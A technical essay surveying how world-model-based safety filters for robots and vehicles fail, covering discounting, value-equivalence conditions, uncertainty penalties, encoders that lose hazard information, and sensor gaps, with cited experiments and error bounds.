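A safety filter needs a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1, because discounting makes distant failures look less serious. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues, and notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value as $\gamma$ goes to 1. Suppose a car is certain to crash in $n$ steps, with a margin of 1 until then and −1 afterwards. The discounted equation gives it the value $1-2\gamma^n$. At $\gamma=0.95$ this is positive when the crash is 14 or more steps away, so a filter with a threshold of 0 would let the car enter a state from which it is certain to crash. At $\gamma=0.99$ the filter makes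 this mistake only when the crash is at least 69 steps away.

### Actions the task policy never takes

A planner mostly needs accurate predictions for good actions, but a safety filter also needs them for bad ones, including actions that no policy tried during data collection. The first question about coverage in *Towards Safe World Models* is whether the training data contain the states and actions that later decisions will rely on.

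The most detailed evidence on a value-equivalent model comes from *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), in which He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's own behavior policy, which had collected the data.

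To test other behavior, He and colleagues evaluated the models on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. The models' reward predictions had larger errors for sequences that the behavior policy was less likely to choose. This pattern held in all three tasks and seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the behavior policy became more deterministic. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating policies that the same agents learned later.

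These errors limited planning. MuZero's search normally follows a policy prior, a network's first guess at which actions are good. He et al. replaced it with a uniform prior and estimated values at the end of each search path by random play inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search with the true dynamics. He et al. also found that in Cart Pole the policy prior kept the search among actions whose values the model predicted more accurately. A safety filter can't rely on a policy prior in this way, because it has to assess whatever action it is given.

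He et al. measured only reward, the signal that MuZero's loss covers. A cost prediction added to such a model would depend on the same learned dynamics, and the data would contain no more evidence about unlikely actions, so we should expect cost predictions to worsen for unfamiliar actions too. The size of the error could differ, since part of the reward error may come from the reward prediction instead of the dynamics, and a hazard may be easier or harder to predict than a score. He et al. also report absolute errors, which don't show whether the model is too optimistic, the kind of error that matters most for a filter. They caution against generalizing directly to methods that add other losses.

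Newer tests cover other kinds of world model, and some do find optimism. *WorldGym* (2025) used a world model to estimate how well robot policies perform. When it added noise to a familiar policy's actions, the model greatly overestimated the resulting values but still ranked the policies correctly. A correct ranking is not enough for a filter, because a model that overrates every action equally would still let dangerous ones past a fixed threshold.

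Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks. Its errors were concentrated in states and actions that were rare in the data. In one type of error, the model predicted a plausible future that was largely independent of the action. This would be especially damaging in a filter, because safe and dangerous actions would get the same score.

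There is also evidence that models can usefully compare actions the policy did not execute. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a policy sampled four actions at each step of 500 games and executed the first. A world model and a value network then judged which candidate was best, and training on these judgments raised the policy's success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%. But all four candidates came from the policy, so they were actions it was fairly likely to take. According to the paper, such comparisons also need calibration against real outcomes. This result fits the findings of He and colleagues, and it provides little evidence about actions that the policy would almost never choose.

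### One function over all actions

It might seem that the model has to give every policy its correct safety value, just as joint equivalence requires every policy's cost value. A filter with one constraint needs much less. Assume that the margin function is right and that, for every state and action, the model gives the correct average of the true solution $V^*$ over next states:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[V^*(S')\mid s,a\big]=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[V^*(S')\mid s,a\big].$$

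Let $\tilde{\mathcal{B}}$ be the model's version of the discounted safety operator $\mathcal{B}$. The two operators differ only in this average, so $\tilde{\mathcal{B}}V^*=\mathcal{B}V^*=V^*$. Since $\tilde{\mathcal{B}}$ has only one fixed point, that fixed point is $V^*$. The model can be wrong about everything else, including the safety values of policies that act less safely than they could.

In a problem the size of the factory, with 18 states and 8 actions, the condition fixes 144 averages, one for each state-action pair. The model's 18 transition probabilities for each pair must add up to 1 and give the right average, but they are otherwise unconstrained.

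But training on reward does not make a model meet even this condition. Suppose the overheating robot has a margin of 1 when cool and −1 when hot, and the final states keep these values. The action "fast" overheats the robot half the time, so the true average safety value after it is 0, but in the model where nothing overheats, the average is 1. With a small positive threshold, a filter rejects "fast" under the true dynamics and accepts it under this model, although every reward value in the model is correct.

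#### How errors carry over

Suppose that the model's average of $V^*$ is off by at most $d$ for every state and action. Then $\tilde{\mathcal{B}}V^*$ differs from $V^*$ by at most $\gamma d$. Writing $\tilde V$ for the model's solution and $\|\cdot\|$ for the largest difference over all states, we get

$$\|\tilde V-V^*\|\;\le\;\|\tilde{\mathcal{B}}\tilde V-\tilde{\mathcal{B}}V^*\|+\|\tilde{\mathcal{B}}V^*-V^*\|\;\le\;\gamma\,\|\tilde V-V^*\|+\gamma d,$$

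and therefore

$$\|\tilde V-V^*\|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma}.$$

When the filter evaluates a proposed action, it averages $\tilde V$ over the model's predicted next states, which can add another error of $d$. The total error is at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. A threshold of this size ensures that every action the filter accepts leads to a positive safety value on average in the real environment.

With $d=0.01$, the threshold is 0.2 at $\gamma=0.95$ and 1 at $\gamma=0.99$. A threshold of 1 would rule out every action for the parked car, whose margin is only 1. A filter that looks further ahead therefore needs a more accurate model. These thresholds assume the worst case, because the minimum in the equation discards any error about the future in states where the current margin is the smallest.

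Errors in the margin function have a smaller effect. If the margin is off by at most $m$ in every state, the solution shifts by at most an additional $m$, whatever the discount factor, because raising the margin by $m$ everywhere raises the solution by exactly $m$.

### Filters with a fixed backup policy

Many filters use a backup policy that an engineer has designed in advance, such as "brake in a straight line". *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three families of filters built around backup policies. For a fixed backup policy $\pi_b$, the maximum over actions drops out of the equation, and the safety value satisfies

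$$V_b(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\,\min\big\{\ell(s),\;\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi_b}[V_b(S')]\big\}.$$

The proof is the same as before. To compute $V_b$, the model must get the average of $V_b$ right only for the backup policy's actions. To judge a proposal, it must also get that average right for any action the task policy might propose. The requirement is again for one function over all actions. Using $V_b$ makes the filter more cautious, since $V_b$ is never higher than $V^*$. A filter that can only brake in a straight line will block the car from approaching an obstacle that the car could have steered around.

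A similar filter works for the expected-cost budgets of a constrained MDP. SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keeps track of the discounted cost so far. At step $t$ it executes a proposed action $a$ only if

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^t\,\bar Q_b(s_t,a)\;<\;q,$$

where $\bar Q_b$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking $a$ once and following the backup policy from then on. If the budget is 25 and the cost so far is 15, the action and everything the backup policy does after it may add no more than 10, discounted to the start. The agent can thus always fall back on the backup policy and stay within budget. To make the estimate high enough, SOOPER adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain.

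Wendl and colleagues prove that this rule satisfies the constraint with high probability in every training episode. The theorem assumes smooth dynamics with Gaussian noise, a model with well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, and a backup policy that is safe in every model consistent with the initial knowledge. It does not require an accurate cost value for the task policy, which may explore using any actions the filter allows.

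The filter affects the agent's reward because the backup policy takes over whenever the filter refuses an action. When SOOPER trains the task policy in the world model, it ends a simulated episode as soon as the filter would step in and gives the agent a low estimate of the backup policy's reward value. The agent thus learns to avoid interventions if it can get more reward without them. The model's reward predictions must therefore be accurate for the backup policy as well.

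#### When one function is not enough

Some changes to a constraint add no new requirements for the model. If a regulator requires the car to keep half a meter more distance, the margin and the safety value both fall by 0.5 in every state, so a model that gave the right averages before still does. A new kind of hazard has a different margin function, so the model generally has to give the right averages for another function too.

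A filter may also need a separate safety value function for two hazards at once. A car might avoid the wall ahead by braking and the truck behind by not braking, but have no action that avoids both. The safety value for the pair is then lower than either separate value, and the filter can't compute it from them. The designer can solve for the joint function using the smaller of the two margins at each state, but has to know both hazards when training the model.

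A filter that refuses an action and then picks one of three fixed backup policies needs a safety value for each policy. If it can also switch between them later, the combined behavior is a new policy with its own safety value.

### Finding the function and the data

The function the model has to match, $V^*$, depends on the true dynamics, which the model is still learning. A designer can still check the model without knowing $V^*$ by using the model's own solution, $\tilde V$. If $\tilde V$ has the same average over next states in the model as in the environment, for every state and action, then $\tilde V=\tilde{\mathcal{B}}\tilde V=\mathcal{B}\tilde V$, so $\tilde V$ also solves the true equation and must equal $V^*$. If the averages differ by at most $d$, the earlier bound applies again.

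*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) uses a similar measure for reward, evaluating a model's error on the model's own value function. For safety, a designer could solve for $\tilde V$, compare the model's averages with real transitions, retrain the model and solve again, but the argument does not guarantee that this process converges.

The check has to cover all states and actions, because a good result along one trajectory can be misleading. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a filter that adjusts its threshold when its safety estimates disagree with an update based on the next state. In their test, a simulated car drove onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The measured disagreement stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed. The filter had learned its values from the wrong dynamics, so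 its estimate for the next state was also wrong and agreed with its estimate for the current one.

The other difficulty is that data near failures are scarce, because people who collect data usually try to avoid accidents. If an action causes a failure 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 trials will include no failures. A model trained on those trials could be quite accurate on average and still rate the action as perfectly safe. Taking the maximum over actions makes this worse, because the backup policy, like a planner, favors actions that the model overrates. According to *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), scoring more candidate actions increases this risk, especially for actions that are rare in the data.

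That paper suggests giving rare actions more weight in training, training further on the actions the planner tends to choose, or trying actions in the real world and adding the results to the data. For a filter, the second remedy would mean training on the actions the task policy proposes as well as those of the backup policy.

Keeping records of failed attempts also helps. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained pairs of world models on the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 attempts by a robot policy, including failures. In each pair, one model's attempts came from an early version of the policy that behaved in more varied ways, and the other's came from the final version. The model with the more varied data made smaller errors at every prediction horizon on both tasks.

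Hansen and Wang collected data where their model seemed least reliable. They ran candidate action sequences inside the model, chose the one with the highest predicted error, and executed it in the environment. As few as 50 trajectories from the environment were enough to adapt the model to an unfamiliar task. However, their environments were simulators, and a real robot near a hazard may need to avoid the actions its model is least certain about.

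### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

If the data can't cover every hazard, the filter can at least avoid relying on predictions that the data don't support. As with cost, only optimistic errors threaten safety. Suppose the model never overestimates the average of $V^*$ by more than $d$, though it may underestimate it by far more. Then the same argument, applied in one direction, shows that $\tilde V$ exceeds $V^*$ by at most $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$. A filter could therefore meet the condition by assigning a low safety value to every action whose outcome the model can't predict well.

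Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a filter on this idea, called UNISafe. They first train a world model on recorded camera images, actions and failure labels, together with a classifier that serves as the margin function $\ell$. They then train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. The measure separates disagreement caused by a lack of data from randomness that all the networks predict alike. If the disagreement $u$ exceeds a limit $\epsilon$, UNISafe counts the transition as a failure:

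$$\ell_{\text{new}}=\min\big\{\ell,\;\kappa\,(\epsilon-u)\big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. Because this margin enters the safety Bellman equation, the backup policy learns to stay away from unfamiliar situations in advance, as it does from known failures.

Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to calibrate the limit on held-out recordings so that most familiar trajectories stay almost entirely below it. In a test with a simulated car whose training data contained no failures, UNISafe recognized 95% of unsafe states, but raising the limit by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

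In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each method from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

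Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures cut the failure rate from 30% to 20% and slightly raised the success rate, even though the filter intervened about five times as often. The version that doesn't separate randomness from missing knowledge had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, using 720 training recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, fewer failed with UNISafe than with the filter that accounts only for recorded failures.

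A failure rate of 20% is still high, and UNISafe offers no guarantee for the system as a whole. Its calibration limits false alarms on familiar data, but it can't ensure that the networks disagree whenever the model is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied world models of the Dreamer type, which UNISafe uses, and found that long predictions starting in unfamiliar states tended to drift back toward familiar ones. The disagreement then shrank while the real error remained large. Disagreement was still informative about single steps, but a filter computes its safety values from long chains of predicted steps, and a chain that drifts back to familiar, safe states hides the danger.

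Cao and Bansal saw both kinds of mistake in UNISafe. On the slippery patch, its networks agreed with one another until the car crashed. This test was severe because the surface changed after training, and Seo and colleagues state that their method assumes no unknown disturbances. In a simulated robot-arm task, UNISafe had the fewest failures when Cao and Bansal disturbed the model's timing or delayed its camera images, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled.

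Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next observation. When recent errors are large, it takes the lowest safety value among all latent states within a certain distance of the prediction. On a real robot with delayed images, it prevented about twice as many failures as the next-best filter. It reacts only to errors that have already appeared, so it offers less protection against a single unfamiliar action that causes an immediate failure.

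### When the outcome is random

A filter can also fail with a perfectly accurate model, because the safety equation averages over next states. In the earlier example, the robot ends hot in 10% of episodes, while in the model it always ends warm, and the expected cost is 0.1 in both. If the margin is the limit of 0.5 minus the cost, the average margin at the end is 0.4 in both. The model therefore satisfies the one-function condition, but with a threshold below 0.4 the filter accepts an action that breaks the limit in 10% of episodes.

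Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, note that such a value is little use for hard constraints in random environments. They describe replacing the margin with a marker that is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, the equation then gives the lowest achievable probability of ever failing, and the filter can refuse any action for which this probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. The model in which the robot always ends warm does not match this function.

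Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, judge an action by its worst plausible outcome instead of the average. Their example is a car that sometimes turns left when told to turn right. If there is an obstacle on the left, telling the car to turn right is dangerous even when the path on the right is clear. Their filter considers a range of next latent states around the model's prediction and excludes those unlike anything in the data, because otherwise the range could include a disaster after any action. On a real robot arm, the filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

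A worst-case filter still depends on only one safety function for each constraint, but the model must give the correct lowest value of that function across the next states that can actually occur, rather than the correct average. The model therefore can't leave out a rare failure or replace it with a mild outcome that always occurs.

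## What happens when the learned state leaves out the hazard?

So far, the model has had the same states as the environment and could be wrong only about how they change. Most world models also have to learn their states, and they predict everything from the encoder's latent state. If the encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent state, every later component receives the same input for both.

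The set of real states that an encoder $E$ maps to one latent state $z$ is the fiber of $z$:

$$E^{-1}(z)=\{s : E(s)=z\}.$$

If the encoder of the one-step robot records whether the robot has acted but not its temperature or which action it took, the hot and cool final states form one fiber. Adding a cost prediction to this model does not solve the problem, because the prediction must be the same for both states. If an engineer trains it with squared error, the best value for a fiber is its average cost in the training data. A robot that chose "fast" in 10% of its training episodes ended 5% of them hot, so the model predicts a cost of 0.05 for every policy. That puts "always fast" within the budget of 0.1, although its true cost is 0.5. If the robot had chosen each action half the time during training, the model would predict 0.25 for every policy, and the planner would reject even "always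 slow", whose true cost is 0.

This error is hard to notice on ordinary test data. The prediction is right on average for the policy that collected the data, and the remaining error looks like randomness in the environment.

### Missing from the observation or dropped by the encoder

Information about a hazard can be lost in the observation or in the encoder. An agent usually receives an observation $o=g(s)$, such as a camera image, rather than the state itself. If the hot robot and the cool robot look the same on camera, the temperature never reaches the encoder. If the image includes a temperature gauge, the encoder receives the temperature but may still discard it.

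Better training can help only when the observations contain the temperature and the encoder drops it. If the observations leave it out, the model needs another sensor, or a history of observations that reveals the temperature indirectly. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) state this formally in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. States that produce the same observation also produce the same latent state, so a second encoder can recover only what the first one dropped.

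### How much safety varies within a fiber

*Latent Safety Filters*, by Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, gives a way to measure the damage. As before, let $\ell(s)$ be the true margin, which is positive in safe states and negative in failures. A certificate is a function $\phi$ of the latent state that never overstates the margin:

$$\phi(E(s))\le\ell(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ that the system can reach.}$$

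If $\phi$ is zero or more, the real state is safe. But $\phi$ has only one value per fiber, so it can't exceed the lowest margin on that fiber. If the robot's margin is 1 when cool and −1 when hot, the highest possible certificate for its final latent state is −1. This certificate is valid but useless, because a filter relying on it would treat every final state as a failure.

The fiber defect measures how far the margin can drop. Choose a reference state $s_z$ on each fiber and let

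$$D(z)=\sup_{s}\,\big[\ell(s_z)-\ell(s)\big],$$

where $s$ ranges over the reachable states on the fiber. With the cool state as the reference, the robot's defect is 2. With the hot state it is 0, but the estimate then has to start from −1 instead of 1, so the guaranteed margin is the same. States that are safer than the reference don't count, and neither do features without any effect on safety. An encoder can therefore discard nearly everything about a scene and still have a defect of zero.

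### A perfect latent model that misses the danger

A latent model can have no prediction error at all while the real system becomes arbitrarily unsafe. *Latent Safety Filters* proves this with a system of two numbers. The control input $u$ moves the first, and the second changes without leaving any trace in the first:

$$\dot x_1=u,\qquad \dot x_2=x_1-a\,x_2,$$

where a dot marks a rate of change. The encoder keeps only $x_1$, so $z=x_1$, while the true margin is $1-x_1-0.5\,x_2$.

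Suppose $a=-1$, which makes $x_2$ unstable, and $x_1$ and $u$ stay at 0. If $x_2$ starts at 0, it stays there and the margin is always 1. If $x_2$ starts at 0.1, it grows as $0.1\,e^t$. The margin becomes negative after about 3 units of time and then falls without limit. In both cases the latent state is always 0, and the latent model $\dot z=u$ predicts it perfectly.

A monitor that reads only latent states and inputs cannot distinguish the two runs, because it receives the same data from both. Both kinds of warning signal described earlier for safety filters would therefore miss the hazard. The networks whose disagreement UNISafe measures would agree, and Cao and Bansal's comparison of predicted and observed latent states would show no error. Recalibrating their thresholds would not help. Only a monitor with information that bypasses the encoder could detect the danger.

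There is also no certificate, since the margin has no lowest value on the fiber. The impossibility depends on $x_2$ being hidden from the latent state, being unstable, and having an unbounded effect on the margin. If $x_2$ also influenced $x_1$, so that $\dot x_1=u+c\,x_2$, the agent could calculate $x_2$ from the motion of the latent state as $(\dot z-u)/c$, although a small $c$ would make this calculation very sensitive to noise. If the harm leveled off, as with a margin of $1-x_1-0.5\tanh(x_2)$, then $0.5-x_1$ would be a certificate, because $\tanh$ never exceeds 1. A filter could then keep the system safe by keeping $x_1$ at or below 0.5, however large $x_2$ became.

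### Hidden quantities that settle down

The remaining way to avoid the problem is for the hidden quantity, $x_2$, to be stable. With a positive $a$, $x_2$ moves toward $x_1/a$ instead of growing forever. In the table, $x_1$ stays at 0.5 and $x_2$ starts between −0.5 and 0.8, with $x_2=0$ in the reference state. An estimate that ignores $x_2$ gives a margin of $1-x_1=0.5$ throughout.

| Decay rate $a$ | Upper limit of $x_2$ | Fiber defect | Estimated margin | Worst true margin |
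|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 or below | None | Infinite | 0.5 | Unbounded |

A designer who knows how the hidden quantity behaves can subtract the defect from the estimate to get a correct lower limit. More generally, if the hidden quantities start within $V_0$ of zero, differences between them shrink at a rate of at least $a$, and the rest of the system pushes them with a strength of at most $\kappa$, then they stay within $V_0+\kappa/a$ of zero. Two states on one fiber are therefore at most $2(V_0+\kappa/a)$ apart. Multiplying this distance by the steepest slope of the margin along the fiber gives an upper limit on the defect. Slower decay raises this limit because it makes $\kappa/a$ larger.

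For linear systems, the paper gives an almost exact condition for when a finite margin is enough. A linear system's motion splits into modes, patterns that each grow or decay at their own rate. Under some boundedness conditions, and leaving aside modes that neither grow nor decay, a finite margin is enough if the safety margin doesn't depend on any hidden, growing mode. If it does, no continuous certificate exists. Letting the controller remember past latent states doesn't change the result, because those states are the same in the safe and unsafe runs. A designer who knows the linear dynamics can check the condition before training any policy or filter.

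### A margin for the model and a margin for the encoder

A real latent model also makes prediction errors, which require a margin of their own. Suppose a controller keeps a latent safety estimate $\phi$ from falling too quickly, so that in the model its rate of change is always at least $-\mu\phi$ for some positive constant $\mu$. In the model, $\phi$ can then approach zero from above but never cross it. If the real latent state's velocity differs from the model's by at most $\eta$, and $L$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$, then in the real system

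$$\dot\phi\;\ge\;-\mu\,\phi-L\eta.$$

At $\phi=-L\eta/\mu$ the right-hand side is zero, so $\phi$ can't fall further. This gives the first margin, $\sigma=L\eta/\mu$, which Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*.

The second margin is the fiber defect. If $\phi$ doesn't overstate the margin at the reference state of any reachable fiber, then

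$$\ell(s_t)\;\ge\;\phi(z_t)-D(z_t)\;\ge\;-(\sigma+\bar D),$$

where $\bar D$ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The lower limit is negative, so it does not yet guarantee safety. The designer has to subtract $\sigma+\bar D$ from the estimate that the filter enforces and check that the controller can still enforce it.

With $L=0.5$, $\eta=0.8$ and $\mu=4$, the first margin is 0.1. Halving the prediction error would halve the first margin but leave the second unchanged. In the system with the unstable hidden number, the first margin is zero and the second is infinite. This is consistent with the safety theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, which certifies a latent state only if the encoder maps no unsafe state to it. In that system, the encoder maps at least one unsafe state to every latent state.

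### Encoders for a pole on a cart

An encoder can easily lose a hazard, as a familiar control problem shows. A cart has to balance a pole on a track that extends 2 meters to either side of the center. The margin is $1-|p|/2$, where $p$ is the cart's position. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart but not on the cart's position, so an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity can have an exact latent model. In *Latent Safety Filters*, two simulated runs with the same initial pole angle had identical latent histories, although one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

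For the main experiment, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian trained small neural networks to compress the four state variables into two. Every network learned to predict the motion of its latent state and to imitate an expert controller. In one variant, a linear readout also had to recover the cart's position from the latent state. There were 30 random seeds per variant:

| | Without position readout | With position readout |
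|---|---|---|
| Imitation error | 1.0 N² | 1.0 N² |
| Typical error in cart position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Mean latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound counts as usable if it leaves some range of cart positions in which the estimated margins would guarantee safety. The comparison excludes one encoder without the readout because its controller drove the cart off the track. In that run, the margin estimated from the latent state was still 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track.

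A designer could not have used imitation error or latent-model error to tell which encoders to trust. The average model error was slightly higher with the readout, though this difference could be due to chance. The average error in cart position was misleadingly small, at 14 centimeters on a 4-meter track. A defect of 0.8 corresponds to 1.6 meters of cart position, and in the worst cases the encoders gave almost the same latent state to a cart near the center and a cart about 1.5 meters away.

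The experiment doesn't show that the readout prevented accidents, because all 59 remaining encoders kept the cart on the track. The defects are sample estimates that can be too high or too low, so they help diagnose an encoder but don't certify it. The number of usable bounds also depends on the design constant $\mu$, which was 4 in the comparison above. At $\mu=1$, only 3 of the 30 encoders with the readout had a usable bound, but no encoder without the readout had one at any setting tested.

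### A training loss that allows unstable modes to disappear

These encoders received the full physical state but still lost information about the cart. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove that a common training objective allows such losses. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting the next latent state instead of the next image. An encoder could make prediction trivial by mapping every observation to the same point, so training includes a penalty that keeps the latent states spread out. The penalty analyzed in the paper pushes the distribution of latent states toward a standard normal.

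The proof works by constructing an encoder that keeps only stable modes. For a small example, let an input $u$ drive one growing and one decaying quantity:

$$g_{t+1}=1.2\,g_t+u_t,\qquad d_{t+1}=0.5\,d_t+u_t.$$

Suppose the encoder keeps only $d$, rescaled to have variance 1. The next latent state is then perfectly predictable from the current one and the input. If $d$ is normally distributed in the data, the penalty is also minimal. The encoder has discarded $g$, which grows by 20% per step, and an encoder that kept it could not achieve a lower loss. But a controller that sees only this latent state can't stabilize $g$. Toso and colleagues prove that a linear system can be stabilized from its latent state exactly when every mode that doesn't decay by itself remains observable through the encoder.

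Their remedy is a second network that reconstructs the agent's actions from the first and last latent states of a short sequence. If the encoder discarded a direction that the actions can reach, two action sequences could end in the same latent state, and the network could not determine which one the agent took. For linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, exact reconstruction therefore guarantees that the encoder keeps every direction reachable within the sequence.

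Toso and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart and pole, using images and motion sensor readings as the model's inputs. A linear controller designed from the latent model failed in all ten trials with the ordinary objective and succeeded in all ten with action reconstruction. However, two planners that search over action sequences and replan regularly succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even with the ordinary objective. The models had evidently kept some information about the unstable motion, so training does not always cause the omission that the theorem shows is possible under this loss.

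The remedy is also limited for safety because it preserves only information about what the agent's actions can influence. In the example of the factory whose emissions do more harm in some winds than in others, production doesn't affect the wind, so reconstructing the factory's actions wouldn't train the encoder to record the wind.

### When the camera can't see the hazard

Changes to the training loss can't recover information that the sensors never captured. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used a real robot arm to test safety controllers that lacked such information. They distinguish estimation gaps, where the observations don't show whether the system is currently safe, from prediction gaps, where the observations show a failure once it happens but don't let the agent foresee it.

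#### Hot wax and hidden rice

In the test of an estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72 °C. Its normal policy was to leave the pan in place, so a safety filter had to lift it in time. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on ordinary camera images and another on both ordinary and infrared images, using 180 recorded trajectories. In 20 trials each, the filter using the model trained with infrared always lifted the pan, while the filter using the other model failed to lift it in 85% of its trials.

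The camera-only filter stepped in at about 69 °C on average, below the limit, but its backup policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. Its world model had not learned how lifting the pan affects the temperature. In one recorded sequence where the robot safely lifted the pan, the camera-only model predicted that the wax would overheat, while the model with infrared correctly predicted that it wouldn't.

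In a simulated version of the task, the filter can go wrong in another way. A vehicle heats up inside a hot region, but an ordinary camera shows the overheating only after the vehicle leaves. The filter trained on these images learned to stop inside the region, where the vehicle kept heating but no failure appeared in the images. The filter trained with infrared images learned to accelerate out of the region.

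In the prediction-gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show spilled rice, but not whether the bottle held any beforehand. One model used only the camera, and a second also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused one. The model with touch did so only once. Missing information may not fully explain the camera-only model's errors. Half of the bottles in the training data were empty, so a model that can't see inside might be expected to put the probability of a spill at roughly 50% for a steep tilt, but the camera-only model often put it lower.

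#### Measuring what the observations reveal

To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues measure the mutual information between the observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$, as a share of the label's total uncertainty:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}=1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, which measures its uncertainty, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the observation is known. They estimate $H(Y\mid X)$ by training a linear classifier on the encoder's output and measuring its average logarithmic loss. Apart from sampling error, this loss can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so the method gives a lower bound on the information. A low score could also mean that a linear classifier is too simple to extract what the encoder kept.

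| Sensor | Wax: share of uncertainty removed | Wax: accuracy | Rice: share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 22% | 87% | 96% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 80% | 97% | 22% |
| Both | 85% | 98% | 97% |

For the wax, the gap is obvious from the information measure but looks small from the camera-only classifier's accuracy of 87%. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe examples equal weight, was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

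For the rice, the camera's score is nearly perfect because the label marks whether rice has already spilled, so this measure can't detect a prediction gap. To test prediction, Kim and colleagues run the world model 16 steps ahead on held-out recordings and check whether it correctly predicts failures. The two rice models had almost the same overall scores because most outcomes were easy to predict. When the models disagreed, the one with touch was right about three quarters of the time.

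#### Two partial remedies

One remedy for the estimation gap is to use the infrared camera only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received ordinary images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The ordinary images still contained little information about the current temperature, and the information score remained low at 15%. But the model predicted the consequences of actions much better, and this was enough for it to learn that lifting the pan helps. The filter was less good at judging when to act, intervening at about 67 °C on average, compared with 71 °C for the filter with a working infrared camera, and its intervention temperatures varied nearly three times as much.

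For the prediction gap, they left the models unchanged and made the filter stricter. They collected the predicted probabilities for 50 movements that had caused spills and set the threshold so that the filter would accept about 12% of such movements. With touch, the filter could allow any movement with a predicted spill probability below 24%. With the camera alone, the threshold had to be 2%. They then ran 50 trials for each filter and type of bottle:

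| Filter | Full bottle: allowed to pour | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target for full bottles, so calibration worked as intended. But the camera-only filter did so by also blocking most harmless movements. It allowed full bottles to pour about as often as empty ones, as we would expect if the two kinds of bottle shared a fiber.

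### Encoders trained on reward alone

None of these models learned from reward values alone. The cart-pole encoders learned from latent dynamics and imitation, the wax models from image reconstruction and failure labels, and the JEPA models from latent prediction. The rice models used pretrained image features. We therefore can't tell from the failure rates how often a reward-trained encoder would lose a hazard. But the definition of a fiber, the argument against monitors and the bound with two margins still apply to reward-trained models, because they don't depend on how the encoder was trained.

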